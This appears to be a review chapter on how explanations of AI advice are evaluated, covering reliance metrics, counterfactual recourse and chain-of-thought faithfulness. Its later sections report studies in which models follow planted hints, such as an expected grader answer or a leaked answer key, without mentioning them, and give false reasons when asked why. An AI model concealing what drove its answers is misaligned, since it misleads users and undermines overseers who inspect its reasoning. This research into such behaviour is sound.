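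### Predicting what the AI will do

Simulatability is how well a reader of an explanation can predict what the model will do on an input. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and work out what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.

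In a forward question, participants might predict what the chatbot will advise a man whose headache began suddenly while he was lifting weights. In a counterfactual question, they might predict what the woman would have had to write for the chatbot to advise an ordinary appointment. Researchers score participants by the share of predictions they get right, then compare that score with chance or with the scores of people who saw no explanation.

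Forward simulation fails as a test of understanding if the rationale leaks the answer. Anyone who reads "this needs an ambulance because it began suddenly" can predict that the chatbot will recommend an ambulance, even if she doesn't know why a sudden start matters. Deleting the word "ambulance" may not be enough, because the rest of the text may still support only one option. Joshi and colleagues had people rate whether each rationale leaked its answer. Asking about a new input is safer, because the reader has to apply the reason.

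Baer and colleagues designed their explanation so that it did not reveal the AI's answer. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap marked the stretch but not the class, so people had to look at the line and work out the rule. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

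| Overlap between the heatmap and the stretch that mattered | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

This experiment tests one of the links that concerned Doshi-Velez and Kim. Developers often compare explanation methods by computed faithfulness scores, assuming that a higher score means better understanding. People did better with exact heatmaps than with those at 70%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with exact heatmaps, many people stayed near chance.

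People who could predict the AI's classifications also couldn't always describe its rule. With exact heatmaps, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, but only 12 of them could describe the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. If a study used only one of these tests, the choice of test would determine whether those 11 people counted as understanding the AI.

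A person can also predict an AI's answers perfectly without knowing whether they are right. She might learn that the chatbot attributes symptoms to migraine whenever someone mentions bright lights, without realising that this is dangerous.

### Scoring texts for patients

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls its tool for scoring patient leaflets the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach (2013), in *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide*, provide one version for print and another for audiovisual material. The print version has 17 items on understandability, such as whether the text uses common, everyday language, and seven on actionability, such as whether it clearly identifies at least one action the user can take. A rater gives each item 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree", and leaves out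 items that do not apply. For each of the two scales,

score = 100 × points given ÷ number of items that apply

Researchers commonly treat 70% as the threshold for an adequate text.

Five of the actionability items apply to the original headache reply, because the other two concern calculations and charts. A rater would probably give the reply one point for naming an action (see a doctor) and one for addressing the reader directly, but none for breaking the action into steps, offering a tool such as a checklist, or using pictures. Its score would be 2 out of 5, or 40%. "Call 999 now" would score 40% or 60%, depending on whether the rater thinks a single step needs breaking down. Both scores are below the threshold, though few instructions are easier to act on. The rating tool evidently suits leaflets better than short replies, although researchers now use it for chatbot answers too, sometimes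 with a language model as the rater.

None of the items covers whether the advice is right. An illustrated leaflet that told people with a sudden, extreme headache to take painkillers and lie down could score 100% on both scales.

A PEMAT score is a rater's prediction of what patients will understand and be able to do, since patients do not complete the form themselves. Some evidence supports these predictions. AHRQ reports that the developers ran four rounds of reliability tests with untrained raters and compared the scores with consumer tests and readability measures. But a rater working through a leaflet at a desk may overlook something that would stop a frightened patient at home.

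### Accepting and rejecting advice

Measures of behaviour record which advice people follow. They require an AI whose errors the researchers know. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two rates, agreement with right AI answers and error recovery. Palod and colleagues add false trust, which is the share of wrong answers among those that a person judges correct:

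false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Suppose an AI answers 20 yes/no questions, 10 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Without a rationale, a reader accepts 6 of the correct answers and 5 of the incorrect ones. With a persuasive rationale, she accepts 9 correct answers and 6 incorrect ones. With a cautious rationale, which mentions reasons for doubt, she accepts 7 correct answers and 4 incorrect ones.

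| | No rationale | Persuasive rationale | Cautious rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| False trust | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The persuasive rationale raises accuracy by 10 points, lowers false trust by 5 and has the highest d′, but the reader also accepts one more wrong answer than before. False trust falls because she accepts three more right answers too, so wrong answers make up a smaller share of those she accepts. If accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the persuasive rationale leaves her worse off. With a possible bleed around the brain, the harm could easily be that large.

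Accuracy is the same with both rationales, so a study should report at least the two acceptance rates. Readers can work out the rest of the table from those.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If the reader without a rationale kept the same acceptance rates but the AI were right 90% of the time, her false trust would be about 8% instead of 45%. Palod and colleagues used an AI that was wrong half the time, so their percentages don't apply to a chatbot that is usually right. They also point out that a person can keep false trust low by rejecting nearly everything.

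If the questions had more than two options and the reader with the persuasive rationale correctly replaced only two of the four wrong answers she rejected, her error recovery would be 20% and her accuracy 55%.

Some experiments have people answer first, then see the advice and answer again. For numerical estimates, a common measure is weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number as a fraction of the gap. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5, whether or not 200 was a good estimate. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) objected to such measures for this reason and, as Palod and colleagues report, proposed measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Using the first answers, researchers can look only at cases where the advice could make a difference, and count how often people who started out wrong switch to right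 advice and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice.

Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they, or the AI, are right. To measure it, researchers group judgements by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that were correct. If the reader with the persuasive rationale were 80% confident in every judgement but right in only 65% of them, she would be overconfident by 15 points. Good calibration isn't enough either, because without a rationale she could say "55%" every time and be perfectly calibrated while hardly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

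Many studies record confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, which can show when confidence and accuracy diverge but not whether someone is overconfident. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then its explanation. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

### How well ratings and simpler tests predict decisions

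Studying decisions takes a lot of resources, so researchers have often used ratings or prediction tasks instead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about both in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people pictures of meals and a simulated AI's estimate of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

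In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide. The AI explained its decisions either by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients. People predicted equally well with both explanations (64%), and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with an explanation. Of these, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. Most people in the second experiment therefore preferred the explanation that helped them less in catching errors, and this difference between the explanations had not appeared in the prediction task.

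Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains this, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when they only have to decide. The two experiments also differed in that the prediction task gave people the true fat content, so they never had to judge it. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They also found that the method of observation can affect the results. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Measures that require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice could have a similar effect, since Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided best when they had to do this.

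Newer studies mostly support the warning about ratings. In the experiment with line graphs, 40% of the people who saw heatmaps with 70% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to guessing. With all groups combined, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with correct predictions. The correlations reached 0.43 for exact heatmaps but were mostly near zero for the others. Ratings were therefore least informative for flawed explanations, where a warning would be especially useful.

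The pension study's results were more mixed. People were as satisfied with the AI that gave placebic explanations as with the one whose explanations helped. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier chess-puzzle study by the same team, also found that useful explanations raised scores without changing the ratings. But in the pension study, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with their practice (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32).

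These findings are compatible. Ratings can partly indicate which people did well without indicating which explanation was better, and a developer choosing between two rationales needs to know which is better. The participants had also seen their errors and bonuses before they filled in the survey, so some may have given high ratings simply because they were pleased with their results.

Palod and colleagues found that people can judge an AI's answers less accurately when they rate its explanations as helpful. When people rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers that came with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so people who distrusted them were usually right, and the result doesn't mean that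 unhelpful traces are better. With dual explanations, which argue both for and against the answer, people instead did better when they found the explanation helpful, judging 64% of answers correctly compared with 51% when they did not.

The clearest contrary result comes from Cohen and colleagues, who also gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Explanations by a language model received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and they also led to the highest accuracy and error recovery, so the ratings alone would have identified the best option. The ratings were less reliable lower in the ranking. Students gave the AI's probabilities a higher average trust rating than expert-written explanations (4.0 against 3.8) but answered fewer questions correctly with the probabilities (47% against 55.5%). Each group had only 20 students, so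 both of these smaller differences are uncertain.

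## Interviews and surveys on what people need in order to act

Ratings can show that people liked a rationale, but not what they wanted to do with it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers about this. They gave each participant a scenario and a picture of an AI system's screen. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating, and the teachers imagined placing a student in a course at the right level. The buttons on the screen did nothing, so participants described what they expected each one to show and what they would do next.

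Two of the researchers sorted 737 quotes by the information participants wanted and the actions they would take with it. Both coded 160 of the quotes as a check, and they mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.84, where 1 is perfect). They identified 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions involve using the system, such as correcting an error in the data, 17 happen outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist, and 30 are mental, such as comparing the recommendation with what one already knows.

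| Information | What participants would do with it |
|---|---|
| Which of the patient's details led to the recommendation | Think of other drugs if the patient has reacted badly to this one |
| How different test scores would change a student's placement | Change the decision, or ask for help with the system |
| Clinical guidelines, research papers or state averages | Compare the recommendation with them, or consult a colleague |
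| What each drug costs | Judge whether the patient could afford to keep taking it |
| How to report a problem, and how soon someone will respond | Ask for help, or stop using the system |

Timing mattered to both teachers and doctors. One teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error, because students need their placements straight away. One doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. Another teacher, asked to consider a model with 95% accuracy, wondered what happened to the other 5% of students and whether they would know how to correct the mistake.

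Mental actions made up 2,190 (82%) of the 2,660 actions the researchers counted. Mansi and colleagues argue that developers should design for these too, but the category is very broad. It includes understanding the model, having feelings about it, and responses such as one doctor's "I would trust the application more". Extra trust may do no good, which is why Orgad and colleagues also ask for evidence of a benefit. Comparing a dose with a guideline is more promising because it can expose a mistake.

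The participants only said what they would do, and the scenarios had no right answers, so the study cannot show which information leads to better decisions. The picture may also have influenced their answers. They mentioned references to trusted sources more than any other kind of information, and the screen had a search bar for finding such sources.

Mansi and colleagues interviewed doctors and teachers, who are experts in their own fields, though not usually in AI (three of the five teachers did teach some). They didn't interview patients or students, whose position in the scenarios is closer to that of the woman with the headache. If experts want to know whom to ask and how long a reply will take, lay people probably do too. But they may be unable to use a link to a research paper, and may need things that no doctor would think to request, such as the meaning of a word.

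### What people want from chatbots

Many people who ask chatbots about their health are trying to decide what to do next. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of US adults had asked chatbots about health in the past year, and that most of them wanted quick advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots that advise patients, cites KFF's finding that 41% of users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health professional. A survey of more than 5,500 adults by West Health (2026) and Gallup found that over half of recent users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor.

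Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) explores why Americans use chatbots for health, drawing on a survey of 3,488 adults. Many of them used chatbots for this purpose, and these users generally found the information useful. They may be right, but someone who wrongly stays at home on a chatbot's advice can also find it useful at the time.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied what might help people judge a chatbot's answer. They first showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, with labels such as "85%" for the chatbot's confidence. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and several would have used this to decide how much to check for themselves, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought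 it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

These readings lead to different next steps. If 85% is the chance that the advice is right, the woman with the headache should check the advice itself. If it is the share of statements that are accurate, she should look for the inaccurate ones. If it means that the chatbot has done the checking, she has nothing left to do. A developer who added the number because users asked for it could therefore leave them unsure how to use it.

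Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Most said they checked answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources, and less often by considering the chatbot's confidence. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the label. The experiment measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether labels or sources help people make better decisions.

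Some people may need a chatbot to ask them questions before it answers theirs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, interviewed 33 people about their own health questions, such as daily headaches and rib pain. The participants valued a chatbot that asked about their situation first, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. Lay people often don't know which details matter, so someone might describe a pain at length and never mention that it came on suddenly unless the chatbot asked.

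Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people talk to two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask for more context. People rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. They had been told not to act on anything they read, so the study measured what people preferred, not whether they got better care afterwards.

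### Preferred explanations for a refused loan

People's preferences also depend on the decision. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, recruited 698 American adults online in early 2022, before today's chatbots. Each person read about one decision by an AI system, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. The loan explanations concerned an applicant with a good credit history but no job:

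- A complete explanation listed everything relevant, including her credit score, savings, lack of income and rent.
- A counterfactual explanation told her that she could have had the loan with a job paying more than $40,000 a year.
- One comparison was with an approved applicant, who had a job and earned $32,500 more.
- Another was with her own situation two years earlier, when she had a job and got a loan.
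- Two more compared her with a similar applicant who was also refused, one briefly and one in full.

Across all the decisions, people ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, understandability and usefulness, and the counterfactual second to last for understandability. For the refused loan, however, they most liked the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved applicant. This makes sense, because someone who has just been refused a loan wants to know how to get one, while someone looking at a film recommendation has no problem to fix.

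Ahn and colleagues defined a useful explanation as one that helps people see what action to take, but they relied on people's own judgments of whether an explanation did this. They acknowledge that they did not test understanding. Some people seem to have preferred explanations that confirmed what they already believed. One wrote that being out of work was "the most critical problem" and liked explanations that mentioned it. This participant may have been right about the loan, but could not have known how the system worked.

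### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) traces the method to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, and credits Sandra Wachter and colleagues with popularising it in 2017. Unlike feature attribution, the method explains a decision rather than a score. Algorithmic recourse, a related idea, aims to give people a set of changes they can actually make to get a better decision.

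To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to an applicant's details that would lead the model to approve them. It minimises c(x, x′) among all x′ that the model would approve, where x is the applicant's current details, x′ is the new details, and c estimates the effort needed to get from one to the other.

Suppose a bank gives an applicant one point for each £1,000 of income, subtracts two points for each £1,000 of credit-card debt, and adds six points if she pays her bills by direct debit (automatic payments from her account). It lends to anyone with at least 30 points. She earns £30,000, owes £3,000 on her credit card and pays her bills by hand.

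| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 30 − 6 + 0 = 24 |
| Her income rises to £36,000 | 36 − 6 + 0 = 30 |
| She pays off the whole card debt | 30 − 0 + 0 = 30 |
| She sets up direct debits | 30 − 6 + 6 = 30 |

The sentence "Had your income been £36,000, we would have granted the loan" is therefore true, and so are the equivalent sentences about debt and direct debits. The program chooses which one to give her by estimating how much effort each change would take. If it rates a rise in income as the easiest change, it will recommend that and may never mention the other two.

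### When the suggested change is impossible

Some changes are impossible for anyone. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of reducing the length of time one has owned a home. A program can exclude such changes if its developers list them in advance. Changes that are impossible only for a particular person are harder to exclude. For example, a bank's program may

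 suggest more shifts to a parent who cannot work them because she has to look after her children, since the bank's data include her income but not her childcare responsibilities.

Changes can also affect each other. If the applicant takes the extra shifts, earns another £6,000 and puts £1,000 of childcare on her credit card, she has 36 − 8 = 28 points. The bank refuses her again, although she reached the income given in the explanation.

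Upadhyay and colleagues tested how people cope when the program that produces explanations lacks a relevant fact. Participants acted as careers advisers to imaginary students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. They chose courses to improve each student's skills and had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the students were short of money and could lose their homes. The program did not have the course timetable. Sometimes its suggestion took three semesters when another plan took two.

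In each of three experiments, about 100 people used both a plain list of the three most important skills, in order, and a more detailed explanation.

| Detailed explanation | Share who preferred it to the list | Students accepted (detailed / list) | Semesters needed when the timetable clashed (detailed / list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 74% | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 76% | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
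| Two counterfactuals | 75% | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

About three quarters of people preferred the detailed explanation each time, but only the pair of counterfactuals clearly got more students accepted. With a single counterfactual and no timetable clash, people's plans were slightly faster than with the list (2.00 semesters against 2.08). When the timetable clashed with the suggestion, people did worse with counterfactuals than with the list. Their successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, only about one in ten was as fast as possible, compared with about half when people had the list. One participant concluded that the student would risk eviction whatever she did, although a faster plan existed.

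The participants were advising invented students for bonuses of up to ten cents. A person facing eviction would probably look harder for a faster plan, but she might not find one if the explanation gave her no idea what else would count. The list showed people what mattered, and they had to work out for themselves how to fit it to the timetable.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included tests with users, and 7% used such tests to compare different methods.

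### When the change affects only the prediction

Setting up direct debits takes the applicant ten minutes and earns her six points, but it doesn't make her better able to repay a loan. The bank's model gives points for direct debits because people whose finances are already steady tend to use them.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in hiring. A company's model learns that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so the company advises a rejected applicant to be more active there. She can install a tool that posts something every day, which will raise her score without improving her programming. A master's degree in software engineering would take much longer but would teach her to program.

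An ordinary counterfactual explanation does not distinguish between these two kinds of advice, because it only has to change the model's answer. König and colleagues recommend a stricter method, improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified. With this method, the bank would suggest that she pay off her debt. The method requires knowledge of what causes what, and they acknowledge that developers rarely have all of it.

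### When the model changes first

The applicant may need a year to pay off £3,000. By then the bank may have raised its threshold to 32 points for reasons unrelated to her, and her 30 points would no longer be enough. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that methods for generating this kind of advice usually assume that the model will not change.

The advice can cause the model to change. If the bank tells thousands of people to set up direct debits, many will do so without becoming more reliable borrowers. When the bank next updates its model on recent customers, direct debits will no longer indicate steady finances and may earn no points, which would put the applicant back at 24 even though she did what the bank suggested.

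König and colleagues compared counterfactual advice with improvement-focused recourse in a simulation based on students' first-year college grades. After they updated the model, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual advice, but did not fall among those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier to make than real ones, so the result shows how badly counterfactual advice can fail but does not measure how often it does.

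König and colleagues prove that advice can stop working even when it makes people more qualified. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company invites any group in which at least half are. It advises rejected applicants to get a degree. They do, but because they started further behind, only 18% of them end up qualified. Once they make up a third of the graduates who apply, the share of qualified graduates falls to about 43%, and the company stops inviting graduates. This didn't happen with improvement-focused recourse in their simulations.

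### What usable guidance states

Together, these studies suggest that usable guidance should state four things, though no study tested the full list.

- The step. It should be something the person can do herself and that improves her situation as well as her score. An alternative helps if her circumstances rule it out, as the internship experiments suggest.
- Its timing. She needs to know when to act, how long the step will take and, if a model will judge the result, how long the present rules will apply.
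- The conditions under which it changes. She should know which facts the advice depends on, because she may know something that the system does not. If a crucial fact is missing, the system should ask for it. In some of its cases, *CARE-Bench* expects a chatbot to do this while also giving brief safety precautions.
- Where to check. This could be a source she can understand or a person she can contact, with some idea of how soon they will reply.

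For the headache, a chatbot could write: "Call 999 now, because your headache started suddenly and is extremely painful. Don't drive yourself to hospital. If I have misunderstood and this is a headache you get regularly, book an ordinary appointment instead. The NHS page on headaches lists the emergency signs." The instruction comes first, so she can act on it before reading the rest.

The bank could write: "Pay off your £3,000 card debt and apply again by 30 June. Paying off the debt will be enough only if your income is still at least £30,000. We will use our present rules until 30 June. If you can't pay off the debt, call us to discuss other options." The bank can write this only if it is willing to keep its rules unchanged until the deadline, which is a policy decision that can't be settled by an explanation method.

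## Tests of rationales without human readers

A bank or a chatbot company can test a rationale before any customer reads it. It can experiment on the model to check whether the stated reasons match what produced the advice, and it can have experts or another language model score the text. These tests cost less than trials with customers, and the company can repeat them with every new model, but they don't involve anyone using the rationale to make a decision.

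### Adding a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its rationale mentions the hint.

The woman with the headache could create the same situation by accident. Suppose the chatbot consistently tells her to call 999, but recommends a dark room whenever her message includes the words "my sister thinks it's a migraine". The sister's opinion must be causing the change, so a rationale that mentions only the pain and the bright lights omits the cause of the new advice.

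Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the right answers to the sample questions in the prompt were always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the answer in that position for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

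Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran similar tests on models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Five of the hints were short pieces of text pointing to a wrong answer, and together they changed 10,276 answers. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each trace openly relied on the hint.

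| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

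The choice of judge strongly affects the measured rate. Young also tried a method that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% under the other method. A trace can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason, and the two methods treat such cases differently. A percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without details of the hints and the judging method.

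Most users never see the trace. In a rougher comparison based only on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of these answers may have been too short to give any reasons, but a user who read only the answer would not have learned about the hint.

### Asking the model why

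Asking models afterwards why they gave an answer doesn't solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models without special training almost never mentioned the hint when asked.

The researchers also included answers that the hint had not caused, which most hint tests leave out. They showed Claude Opus another model's conversation and asked it why that model had answered as it did. When the hint was the user's opinion, Opus attributed the answer to that opinion every time, so it was right only half the time. Its explanations were no more informative than ones that never mention the hint, since neither kind shows which answers the hint caused. Opus would still have scored 100% under Young's measure, which counts only the answers that a hint changed.

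Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint inside the reasoning trace. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein, or the equivalent name in the other lists, appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then began the trace with a sentence telling the model to leave that name out, as if the model had written it. One version gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Another gave an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why the name was missing.

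| Model | Lists that still included the name (plausible / extreme reason) | Explanations that gave the inserted reason (plausible / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% / 26% | 35% / 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% / 8% | 71% / 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% / 8% | 14% / 1% |

The inserted sentence clearly changed the lists, so the text of a trace can affect an answer. But the sentence was a direct order, so ordinary reasoning may have a weaker effect. When the models did not give the inserted reason, they offered others, such as wanting to cover more fields of science.

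Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment and report that internal activity associated with deception was strong while the models wrote these explanations. But the models may just have been writing acceptable answers, as chatbots learn to do, and hatred of humans is not an acceptable reason for leaving out Einstein. Either way, a user who asked why would usually get a false explanation.

### When the answer is already settled

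A model may settle on its answer before it finishes writing the trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested this by cutting off traces after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed during the trace in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

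The average combines tasks with very different results. Not counting changes that lasted only a few sentences, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on about a third of multiple-choice questions and three quarters of mathematics problems with numerical answers. When it only had to choose a software tool, it changed its answer about 1% of the time.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in several model families in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The answer often became fixed in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and later steps did not change its probability. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used probes, small programs that predict a model's answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could detect the final answer long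 before it was apparent from the text. On hard science questions with several steps, the traces showed more genuine reasoning.

Text generated after the answer is settled works much like a post-hoc explanation, even though the user sees it before the answer is stated. It may still be useful. A doctor may suspect a bleed as soon as she hears the word "sudden", then go through the other possibilities as a check, which could have changed her mind even if it did not. Recording only when an answer stops changing does not show whether the later text is such a check or padding.

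### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat an omission as a false report. An explanation in ordinary language has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. A hint can also affect the answer through the reasons the model states. The sister's remark might lead the chatbot to write at length about bright lights, and that passage might lead it to recommend a dark room. The rationale would omit the remark but correctly report the role of the lights.

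Researchers took explanations that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests. In one, they replaced the explanation with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they made the model unlearn individual steps of the explanation and checked again. In some models, more than half of these explanations passed one of the two tests because the stated reasons did affect the answer.

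Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Generating more explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden data or a visual mark. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many single explanations are merely incomplete. Even if they are right, a user who reads only one explanation may still get an incomplete one.

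Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. The two papers agree that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete. They disagree about how much to doubt the rest of the explanation, which the hint test cannot settle.

### Unfaithful reasons for someone who wants advice

As Fok and Weld argue, an unfaithful rationale can still support a good decision if the reader can check it. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined something like a memorised table of rough sums with a separate calculation. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. This misdescribed the model's computation, but a reader can use the method to confirm that the sum is 95.

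When a rationale omits a cause of the answer, the omission matters more if the reader can't check the argument, particularly if the cause was her own message. If the woman with the headache writes that it's probably a migraine, the chatbot may agree because she suggested it and then give medical reasons. She now seems to have two opinions in favour of migraine, but the chatbot's partly repeats her own. Reading the rationale won't reveal this, and the evidence suggests that asking the chatbot why won't either. She could instead run a small hint test of her own by starting a new conversation, describing the symptoms without her guess and seeing whether the advice changes.

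Unfaithfulness is a bigger problem for people who use rationales to inspect the model. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It judged that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of how the model worked. A hospital that checked its system for faults by reading the chain of thought could miss a shortcut that the rationale never mentions.

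### Scores from language models

Many developers now use one language model to judge the output of another. In G-Eval, a common method, the judge receives a description of a quality such as helpfulness, works through a list of checks, and gives a score from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it gives a 4 a probability of 30% and a 5 a probability of 70%, the text scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5, or 4.7.

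In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used this method to score 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the explanation, and its prompt. Some prompts included feature scores from SHAP or a similar method, and others had none. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 rated each explanation for accuracy, relevance to lay people, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

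The ratings were high, averaging 4.66 out of 5 for explanations by DeepSeek R1, 4.29 for those by GPT-4o, and 3.90 for those by Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek R1 was one of the two judges, so it rated its own explanations, and language models tend to favour texts by models of their own family. Averaging the two judges' scores should have reduced this bias.

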